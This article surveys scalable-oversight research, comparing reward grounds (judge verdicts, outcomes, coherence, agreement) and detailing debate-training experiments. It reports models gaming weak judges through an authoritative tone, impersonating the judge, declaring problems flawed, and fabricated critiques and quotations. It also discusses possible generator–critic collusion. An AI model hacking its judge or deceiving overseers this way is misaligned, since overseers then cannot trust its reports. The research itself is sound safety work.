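# What an AI oversight protocol should finally reward: verdicts, outcomes, coherence or agreement

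## What an AI oversight protocol rewards, and the four possible grounds

An AI oversight protocol is a set of rules by which AI systems argue, critique or check work so that a weaker supervisor, either a person or a less capable model, can assess it. One system might write a proof while another looks for errors in it. Several might forecast the same event, or one might answer a hundred related questions so that contradictions show up. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the wider problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor could not tell good work from bad without help.

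The systems in a protocol are usually still in training, and training needs a reward, a number attached to each thing the system does. A judge can assign that number after reading the exchange, or it can come from something outside the exchange, such as the result of an experiment. If neither is available, designers can compute it from how well one system's answers fit together, or from how much several answerers agree. These are the four possible grounds of the reward, meaning the things a protocol can ultimately base it on.

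### Why supervision gets hard

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by the help a person can give. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. There are other tasks a person cannot perform but can recognise when they are done well; the paper's example is a robot doing a backflip. In a third group, the behaviour is too complicated for a person to follow, or the answer has a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

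On some narrow tasks, the supervisor is already less accurate than the model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked five annotators which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but only about 60% accurate. A language model that learned from correct labels reached 80%. Training the model on the annotators' labels would teach it to do worse than it could.

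Human labels are also expensive, and developers typically collect them in advance, so during training a model's answers drift away from the kind that people rated. Labels from other models come faster, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes them as uneven in quality and brittle under adversarial pressure.

### How a number becomes behaviour

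Reinforcement learning is the step that turns rewards into habits. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of where rewards come from, set out a common recipe. The model writes a group of answers to one question, each answer receives a reward *r*, and the training program computes

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

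It then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less so. Whether an answer is true affects this step only through its reward, *r*. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. Their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Rewards of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 give exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. So a judge that only slightly favours long answers can push a model towards length as hard as one that strongly favours them, if length is the only difference within a group that affects the judge's scores.

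A flawed *r* can be useful for a while. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a worked example with three possible outputs. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that happens to raise the score.

| Output | Probability at the start | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Middling | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
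| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Among the starting model's outputs, higher reward goes with higher quality because the hack almost never appears. Their average quality is 0.743. Training multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(*r*/λ) and rescales, where λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a smaller λ means heavier optimisation. As λ falls, average reward keeps rising, but average quality rises and then falls. Quality is 0.82 at λ = 0.1, mostly because the model produces the middling output less often, but drops to 0.78 at λ = 0.01 and 0.55 at λ = 0.005. As λ approaches zero, the model produces only the hack, which has a quality of 0.4.

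Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better, and it happens outside toy examples. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. Carrying out the plans would have been the ideal test, but it is slow at best and often infeasible. Instead, a frozen copy of the starting model graded each plan against a list of requirements that another model had extracted from a published paper. The frozen grader's scores kept rising, but from about step 120 they no longer agreed with those of a stronger grader not used in training. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect the frozen grader was wrongly rewarding.

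The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the gap between measured and true reward grew predictably as optimisation got stronger. Updating a learned reward with new human feedback slows this growth, but each round helps less. A reward tied to known answers can also diverge from the true goal. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent was rewarded using an F1 score, which gives partial credit. Its score held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

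### Four grounds and one reviewer

The best-known oversight protocol is debate, which Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed in 2018. Two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a person judges who won, and the winner gets the reward. Their central claim was that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They hoped that, if this is true, both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at every equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. In their analogy from complexity theory, perfect play lets a judge with limited computing time settle far harder problems than it could check by itself. In a toy experiment, debating agents revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, raising its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the questions of whether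 the central claim holds beyond statements that are easy to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better at persuasion and deception than they are.

Irving and colleagues also pointed out that AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, is a kind of debate with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. Two copies take turns making moves until the game ends, and the score decides the winner. The turn-taking is the same as in a debate about where to go on holiday, but the reward depends on the score, which persuasion can't change, rather than on a judge's verdict.

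We can compare the four grounds by asking how each would reward an AI reviewer in the same case. The reviewer reads a research plan that would test a tutoring scheme by comparing exam results after a year, counting only the pupils who finish. It reports that the plan is fatally flawed because struggling pupils will quit the tutored group faster than the untutored one, so the tutored group will look better even if tutoring does nothing.

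The protocol could reward the reviewer according to a judge's verdict, which is the decision of a person or model that reads the exchange and says who is right, or how good the work is. If the judge reads the objection and a reply from the plan's defender, then puts 80% on the flaw being fatal, the reviewer earns 0.8. The persuasive objection and the correct one will mostly be the same if the judge understands trial design, but if the judge is impressed by statistical vocabulary, the reviewer will learn to use it.

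External resolution means settling the question by something outside the protocol, such as a later event, a proof checker or a measurement. Here the school runs the study, and the reviewer earns 1 if dropout in the tutored group exceeds dropout in the other by a margin fixed in advance. The reviewer's eloquence doesn't affect the reward. But the reward comes a year later, and if the school takes the warning seriously and redesigns the study, the prediction is never tested. Somebody also has to word the condition well, since the study might fail for a reason the reviewer never mentioned. Verifiable rewards also belong under this ground. A program computes them by running a checker or by comparing an answer with a gold label, which is the known correct answer.

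The designers might instead ask the reviewer a series of related questions, such as whether the two groups will lose pupils at the same rate and whether tracking down the pupils who quit would repair the plan. A reviewer that calls the flaw fatal but also expects equal dropout has contradicted itself, and loses. This protocol rewards internal coherence, which is how well one system's answers fit together, either logically or in the sense that each can be predicted from the others. Wen and colleagues use both senses to choose labels for training data. But a reviewer with a mistaken theory of why pupils quit can apply it consistently to every question and collect the full reward, just as the blog annotators were consistent and wrong two times in five.

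Peer agreement is how well a participant's answer matches other participants' answers, or helps to predict them. Suppose ten reviewers read the plan and seven name uneven dropout. Each of those seven earns 1 for siding with the majority. If reviewers make their mistakes independently, a large majority is good evidence. But if they all picked up the same habit of complaining about dropout, they will raise it against plans where it does no harm, and reward one another for doing so. This is a shared error, a mistake that many answers make in the same direction, so it does not average out. Yang and colleagues identify it as the characteristic risk of rewards drawn from a model's own confidence or from agreement among its samples.

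### What the reward is, what the designers want, what researchers measure

Discussions of these experiments often conflate the reward, the designers' goal and the measure of success. The reward is the number used to update the model. The goal is true and useful answers. The measure of success is what researchers use to evaluate the results afterwards, and it may have played no part in training.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three apart with unusual care. In the baseline version of the experiment, run at Google DeepMind, a model solved mathematics problems and a weaker, frozen model voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes, apart from penalties for bad formatting. The researchers had gold labels for the problems but used them only to plot accuracy, not for training.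 The baseline's accuracy fell while its reward rose, so anyone looking only at the reward curve would have thought the run was a success.

Oversight experiments withhold labels that sit in the same file because they have to imitate tasks that have none. A developer who had labels for the real task would train on them directly. Kenton and colleagues have in mind tasks such as summarising very long documents, open-ended research and weighing competing values. Elasky and colleagues likewise chose code and logic puzzles so that they could check the judge's verdicts against the truth, and they treat transfer to fuzzier subjects as an untested hypothesis. Most of the evidence on oversight protocols has this limitation because it comes from tasks with known answers, which make results easy to measure but also make the protocol unnecessary.

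Careful statistics do not make a judge's verdicts correct. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a scheme in which a judge reviews every answer that an auditor has flagged, plus a random share of the unflagged ones. Suitable weighting then gives an unbiased estimate of the value the judge would assign to the whole set of answers, which the paper explicitly distinguishes from true correctness.

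In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, the task is to judge which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. They set the gold labels by majority vote among four human annotators, so "accuracy" on this test means agreement with a small panel of people. That may be the best standard available, but it is much weaker than a proof checker.

### Four tests for a ground

The basic question about any ground is whether truth earns the most under it. How often the judge ends up right is a poor guide to this, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, show with a deliberately silly protocol. The judge believes whatever the AI tells it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a sample of school mathematics problems, chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would be right over 90% of the time too. Yet a lie would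 have paid exactly as well as the truth. They propose to measure the difference directly, as

log(*p* when arguing for the truth) − log(*p* when arguing for the falsehood),

where *p* is the probability the judge gives to whatever answer the AI argued for. If a truthful agent gets 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the difference is about 0.29 in favour of honesty. For the credulous judge it is zero. The same comparison works for the other grounds: hold the question fixed, and ask what the reviewer would have earned by reporting the opposite.

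An advantage for truth also has to survive heavy optimisation, since training pushes a model towards the cases where that advantage fails. Stopping early is one remedy, but Kenton and colleagues note that without gold labels one cannot tell when performance peaked. Goel and colleagues were able to stop early, at step 100, because they had a stronger model to consult. They point out that a developer training the most capable model has no stronger one and would need human experts.

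The four grounds also differ in which questions they can cover. Outcomes settle only some questions, and fewer still in time to be useful for training. A judge can assess anything it can read and follow, but *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research at New York University and Anthropic, concedes that debate fails when the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. Coherence and agreement cover every question a model can be induced to answer. That is a large part of their appeal, but they produce a score just as easily when the models know nothing about the question.

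The last question is how much time and labour a ground requires. Goel and colleagues needed 225 hours of expert time to compare 100 pairs of plans, with three experts spending 45 minutes each on every pair. In the debate project that the talk describes, student debaters came in for several hours a week over several months, and the human judges reached about 84% accuracy. A majority vote among a model's own samples takes only computing time. Yang and colleagues argue that the resources a reward requires, its independence from the model and its validity should be treated as separate properties, and the tutoring example supports this. The year-long study is independent of the model but slower than the poll of reviewers, which may be circular, and either could still measure the wrong thing.

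### Which ground has the last word

Real protocols often combine grounds. Irving and colleagues expected human time to be scarce and suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, so that most debates would not need a human judge. In the debate agenda described in the talk, judges practise extensively on questions with checkable answers before moving to harder ones. External resolution shapes such a judge, but on a new question the judge's decision determines the debaters' reward. If the judge has a blind spot that practice did not remove, nothing in the protocol overrules the judge, so the ground is still the verdict. Spot checks change this only when the reward is based on the result of the check instead of the verdict.

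Yang and colleagues describe SPELL, a system in which a model acting as verifier learns from its own majority votes. When the verifier learned from those votes alone, its errors accumulated until it marked every answer correct. SPELL limits this drift by testing updates to the verifier against rule-based results on questions with checkable answers. Many of the labels still come from agreement, but on the checkable questions a rule-based result can override it.

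## Training debaters on a weaker model's verdicts

In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the baseline run ended with the judge's approval rising and the model's accuracy falling. The researchers tested whether a second player, rewarded for attacking each solution before the judge voted, would stop the decline. The results, which came out in August 2026, are some of the best evidence on what happens when rewards are based on the verdicts of a judge that never changes, while the systems arguing before it keep improving.

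### A generator, a critic and eight votes

The generator receives a competition-style problem, reasons in private and writes a solution ending in a final answer. The critic reads the problem and the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a short attack. The judge reads both and votes eight times, as in the baseline. The generator's reward *r* is still the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight earn the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The game is constant-sum because the two rewards always add up to one, so one player gains exactly what the other loses. Subtracting a half from each reward would give the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, without changing the equilibria.

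One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, is trained as both generator and critic. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, got 66.7% of the validation problems right when it tried them itself. The generator starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. The researchers chose this pairing because they expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next one during training. In a post accompanying the paper, Kenton and colleagues say that developers would keep only the generator's first answer at deployment and discard the rest of the debate. The researchers would count the protocol as working if the generator's answers were right, even if the critic lied.

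Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had earlier trained debaters on judges' verdicts in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They assigned the debaters sides on reading-comprehension questions, and training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Because the sides were assigned, the debaters could not learn which one to pick. The generator in the Google DeepMind experiment picks its own answer, so training can make its answers better or worse.

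The argument for the critic depends on how much more reward a correct solution earns than a wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge alone gives correct solutions 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.8. If the critic's attacks lower these to 0.7 and 0.3, the generator earns less in both cases, but the gap between them grows from 0.1 to 0.4. On the logarithmic measure proposed by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, the advantage of a correct solution rises from 0.12 to 0.85.

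The critic has no such reason to be truthful. If the solution is correct and the critic admits it, all eight votes will probably go to the generator and the critic will get nothing. If the critic instead raises a quibble that wins one of the eight votes, it gets 0.125.

### What the generator learned from the judge alone

Without a critic, the judge became a worse guide as training went on. Kenton and colleagues tracked this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the gold labels:

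(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and TN count the solutions that the judge rightly accepts and rejects, and FP and FN count those it wrongly accepts and rejects. Perfect verdicts score 1, and verdicts unrelated to the truth score 0. Suppose a generator solves 70 problems out of 100, and the judge accepts 65 of the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63. If the generator then learns to write so persuasively that the judge accepts 69 of the correct solutions and 27 of the wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.20, even though the judge is still right 72% of the time and the generator's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.96.

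Much of what the generator learned had little to do with mathematics. It adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts, and sometimes declared the problem flawed. Most often, it wrote commentary in the voice of the judge or of an absent critic. About 90% of its outputs contained such commentary by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

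One published transcript shows how this worked. A boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in numerical order during the day, and the secretary types the top one whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. In how many orders could the remaining letters be typed after lunch? The generator assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, so it counted only the possible sets of older letters still on the pile and answered 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 could already be finished, or it could arrive later in the afternoon, after some of the older letters had been typed. With *k* older letters left, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704. After reaching 128, the generator wrote a long series of imagined reactions, such as "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob is the experiment's name for the critic and this run had no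 critic. The judge accepted the answer, but its summary of the generator's solution mistakenly put letter 9 last instead of first.

Kenton and colleagues also trained on a fifth of the problems and found that hacking set in faster. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a trick learned on a few problems will work on most others.

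They say reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, questions this account. Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic problems, without a critic, against frozen judges that were nearly all at least as large as the model being trained. After 150 steps, the smaller model had the following results on held-out problems with three judges from the Qwen2.5 family:

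| Judge's size | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

So a judge three times the size of the model can still ruin it. Across Wang's twelve combinations of model and judge, the severity of the hacking correlated with how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start, but twelve combinations are too few to separate this from the effect of the gap between judge and model. The judge doesn't fully explain the flat accuracy in the last row, since rewarding the smaller model with gold labels brought no detectable gain either. The larger model gained about five points from gold labels and nothing detectable from judges. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge made elementary mistakes. It accepted a solution that correctly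 found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that adding more judges helped little. A model trained on its own verdicts, under conditions that suppressed its reasoning, raised its approval rate from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still passed 55% of the wrong answers. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. But this protects a developer only as far as the judge can solve the problems itself. Flash Lite fails on a third of them, and a judge that could solve them all would make debate largely unnecessary.

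### Where the 45% comes from

With a critic in the game, the judge's verdicts stayed about as well correlated with the truth for much longer, and the generator's accuracy levelled off where the baseline's had fallen. At its peak, accuracy on the validation problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with the judge alone. In another version an answer checker replaced the judge, and accuracy peaked at 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an approximate ceiling. Debate therefore recovered

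(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

of the gap between the judge and the checker.

That is a large share of a small gap. Debate beats the baseline by two points of accuracy, and the ceiling comes from a single training run. The share would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The researchers compared three baseline runs with four debate runs, and the debate runs differed in their word limits and prompts. They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but concede that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

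Still, comparing peaks favors the baseline, because a developer without gold labels would not know when to stop training and would probably end up with a later, worse version of the model. Debate plateaued at around 40% of training and stayed there, so the stopping point matters much less. Kenton and colleagues regard this stability as the more important result.

Debate took longer to peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the generator and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable. When they matched generators against critics from slightly earlier and later in training, both players improved at first and then seemed to stop, with no clear sign that they were cycling through strategies to counter each other.

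### What the critic learned

The critic sometimes worked as the designers hoped. In one transcript, the generator had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers. It derived a lower bound of about 15.86 from a condition that was necessary but not sufficient. The critic, restricted to 100 words, correctly objected that no three positive numbers reach that bound (the real minimum is about 15.97), and the judge ruled against the generator.

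More often, the critic pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, or picked at the wording of the problem, for instance asking whether the numbers should be real or complex. The wording complaints rarely won a majority but sometimes won a vote or two. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Critics prompted to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions ended up quibbling in the same way as critics prompted to find the strongest evidence against the solution, because both received the reward 1 − *r*.

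Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic's critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe long critiques. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. They fixed this by penalising critiques that ran over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Even with the 150-word limit, the critic began using bold type and emphatic language, but the generator's accuracy held up. The limit has a drawback, because a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain to a judge that could not have found it alone. The researchers say that debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless something restrains the players.

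A weaker judge needed more debate. When the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to under fifty words, a single critique no longer protected it well. Letting the generator answer the critique brought accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone. The rebuttal had added nothing for the normal judge. In these exchanges, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the generator replied in capitals with accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal, and the generator's first answers, the only part a developer would deploy, were better.

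Another test gave the generator instructions to deceive the judge with a wrong final answer. At first it obeyed, though it sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. Training then raised its accuracy to about the usual peak, with or without a critic, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes than hiding a mistake. But a critic told to mislead a weak judge kept fabricating errors until the end of training, because fabrication was rewarded. Kenton and colleagues call these prompts a relatively mild test, since a model that had acquired a deceptive aim in training might be harder to change.

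Perhaps the most discouraging finding comes from a side experiment that gave the critic a reason to be truthful. The researchers froze the generator and used gold labels to reward the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could often tell who was right but had trouble getting the judge to agree. The judge may change its verdict too rarely, or its votes may be too noisy to learn from. Either way, this limits how much debate can add, because a critic's knowledge is useful only if the judge acts on it.

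### A run in which the judge rejected correct work

A concurrent project with a similar design had less encouraging results. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, on competition problems from the MATH dataset, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The generator's solutions improved, and debate did better than the judge alone. But the critic learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotive terms. In a four-turn version, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts were much less accurate, mainly because it was rejecting correct solutions.

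A generator can improve while its judge deteriorates because the training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive more reward on average than wrong ones, so the generator still learns to produce them. The reward fails only when the judge no longer accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

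The judge had also gone from accepting too many answers in Google DeepMind's baseline to rejecting too many. Elasky and colleagues, who ran debates without training the debaters, also found a bias toward acceptance. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models and protocols they reviewed, at least 70% of the judge's errors were endorsements of wrong answers. A critic who always pushes for rejection helps offset this bias, but a reward of 1 − *r* gives the critic no reason to stop once the judge is balanced.

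Kenton and colleagues suggest several reasons why their judge held up and the one in the concurrent experiment did not. They point out that Qwen, the model used in the other experiment, could already solve most of its problems before training. They think this led the other team to weaken it artificially by capping its reasoning at 768 tokens, whereas their own generator and critic both had plenty left to learn. They also used more capable models and harder problems. These reasons are plausible, but the word limit on their critic may matter as much. Both critics spoke last, but theirs overwhelmed the judge until they restricted it, and the other had no comparably tight limit. The experiments differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference protected the judge. The concurrent results also came from single runs, so some of the contrast could be luck.

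### Whether the critic needs training

Training both sides of a debate is expensive, so it would be convenient if an ordinary, untrained critic did the job. The research group Arcadia Alignment (2026), in *Debate With Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, tested this by selecting among a model's outputs instead of updating its weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker open-weight model scored the resulting debates. The researchers could then simulate a generator that submits its best attempt out of *n*, and a critic that does likewise. If a solution ranks *k*th from the bottom in a pool of *N*, best-of-*n* selects it with probability

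(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

Random choice among 50 solutions picks the judge's favourite 2% of the time, compared with 18% for best-of-10 and 33% for best-of-20. Increasing *n* for one player while keeping it fixed for the other shows what each contributes.

On programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval without a critic lowered accuracy, a form of reward hacking that occurred without any training. Adding a critic prevented this drop, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, but hurt performance on formal proofs in the Lean language, where giving the generator more thinking time helped more than debate. In all three domains, picking the most damaging critique gave almost the same accuracy as picking one at random.

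This appears to contradict Kenton and colleagues, whose preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than the judge alone, and who concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator. The two findings may be compatible, because best-of-*n* can select only from things the model already writes. It would not discover a tactic like impersonating the judge, which spread to nearly every problem during training and, judging by that growth, was rare or absent at the start. A fixed critic may be enough against an untrained generator, but a generator in training has thousands of steps to find what that critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that optimising the critic might start to help only once the generator has learned to exploit the fixed one. Its main analysis used 28 questions and had wide error margins, so it could also have missed a small benefit.

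### Information or a brake

A critic could help in two ways. It could show the judge an error that the judge would have missed. Or it could keep tricks from being rewarded, so that the generator stops drifting towards answers that fool the judge, even though the judge is no better informed. The original case for debate, with its analogy from complexity theory, relies on the first.

An experiment with small image classifiers, also from August 2026, supports the second. It revises the 2018 pixel experiment. The judge sees four of a picture's 36 squares. In the one-player version, an agent names what the picture shows and chooses all four squares to support its claim. In debate, an opponent chooses some of the squares to undermine that claim. The agents are search programs that find the best available move, and the researchers can vary how strongly the programs optimise.

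When the judge had trained only on random squares and then stayed frozen, the lone agent named the right class less often as it grew stronger. Its accuracy fell by about 3 points on ordinary handwritten digits and almost 23 on a harder version of the same images. With an opponent, accuracy ended within about 4 points of its starting level, which is the accuracy from averaging the judge's opinion over random squares. Debate's best result was less than 3 points above that level. The researchers then trained the judge on the games it was judging, so that it learned how to interpret squares chosen by an interested party. After that, any advantage of debate over the lone agent was too small to mean much.

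The analogy with mathematics is loose. A judge can learn a good deal about a picture from random squares but would learn very little from random lines of a proof, and these agents had no arguments to offer beyond the squares themselves. Still, the Google DeepMind results look rather similar, since the critic mainly prevented a decline and the gain at the peak was small. On the other side, the critique of the minimisation problem gave the judge true information it could use, and a rebuttal improved a weakened judge's performance. Kenton and colleagues say they do not understand in detail why debate keeps the judge's performance stable. Because they never trained their judge, their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

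If the critic mostly restrains the model, it will keep the model near the best performance that can be learned from a judge of that ability, and no amount of further debate will improve the model much beyond that.

### How far a fixed judge can carry the reward

A fixed judge can serve as the basis for reward as long as correct answers earn more than wrong ones among the answers the generator currently produces. Those answers change during training, even though the judge does not. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model optimised strongly against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find that source's flaws unless something in the training prevents it. The critic is meant to prevent this, but its reward comes from the same judge, so it can exploit the same flaws.

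In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on oversight, Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute raises a similar concern about human judges. If they err systematically, debaters can steer the argument towards their blind spots. People and models may have different blind spots, though. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that the two respond quite differently to debate.

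For now, keeping the players balanced depends on people monitoring them from outside. The runaway critic was easy to spot without gold labels, since it won almost every debate and its critiques kept getting longer. A milder imbalance would be harder to detect. If the judge wrongly accepted one class of error and wrongly rejected an equal number of sound solutions, the win rates would look normal. For tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest that researchers training smaller models could check the results with a more powerful judge not used in training.

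The protocol also assumes that both players are trying to win. The theory offers no protection if the generator and critic cooperate to fool the judge, and in this experiment they are the same model. Kenton and colleagues accept this and rely on starting from models not yet misaligned enough to collude.

Within those limits, a verdict can be more useful as a training signal than as a judgement on a particular answer. In the concurrent project, the generator improved even though the judge was rejecting correct solutions, because the judge still ranked them above wrong ones often enough. Someone using that judge to choose solutions would have discarded correct ones. Relying on the judge in the Google DeepMind baseline would have meant accepting the wrong answer of 128 for the number of typing orders.

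## The same kind of debate before human and AI judges

In the training runs on mathematics, every judge was a language model. The original proposal called for a human judge, so it matters whether people judge debates better or worse than models do.

Two papers from 2024 reported mixed results for debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and debate helped both human and AI judges. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also included tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate did little better than asking the judge to answer without a debate, and sometimes did worse. Some of debate's early success may have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

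### People who start with the wrong idea

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues put the same kind of debate before people and models, and recorded what each judge believed beforehand. They chose ten developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and laboratory fusion, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and lost interest when the technology looked unviable. Anyone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will find the false statement more plausible.

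Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds, writing at the same time with up to 100 words per turn. For comparison, the researchers ran a consultancy, in which a single copy defended an assigned statement and the judge could ask questions. They did not train any of the models, so the verdicts had no effect on the debaters.

The human sample came to 507 people across five experiments. The researchers asked each person about the general topic first, and kept the groups balanced so that roughly half began with the wrong general belief. These were the results for single judges questioned about the same statements before and after:

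| Protocol | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to the truth | Switched to the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| One adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The lone adviser changed many people's minds, but about as often away from the truth as toward it. Debate moved 19 people to the truth and only 4 away from it. The adviser also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did, while their accuracy fell slightly. The comparison somewhat favors debate, because its judges happened to start ten points lower and had more room to improve. The final accuracies are nine points apart.

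If these verdicts had been used as rewards, the debater defending the truth would have won 53 times out of 92. But of the 45 people who began with the wrong general belief, only 20 chose the true statement after the debate. That was more than double the 9 who chose it beforehand, but a debater facing this group would still have received more reward for defending the falsehood. The debaters in this experiment did not know what their judges believed. A model in training that could guess a judge's beliefs would have a reason to tell the judge what they already thought.

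### Models told what to believe

Carro and colleagues could not repeat this unchanged with AI judges, because the models could already answer most of the questions correctly. They therefore wrote a general belief, either true or false, into each model's instructions, and also tested the models without one. The figures below show the models' accuracy before and after reading the debate.

| Judge | No belief supplied | True belief supplied | False belief supplied |
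|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate strengthened a false belief in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 but weakened it somewhat in Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, so the paper's title oversimplifies when it says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate. Without a supplied belief, Claude lost six points but was still right far more often than the people were. People responded better to the debates, but they knew much less to begin with.

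The comparison is also difficult because the models were told which view to hold, while nobody had told the human participants to hold their mistaken beliefs. The instructions asked the models to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the falsehood may just have been following the first instruction. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions conflict. They also suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and these models already had the facts.

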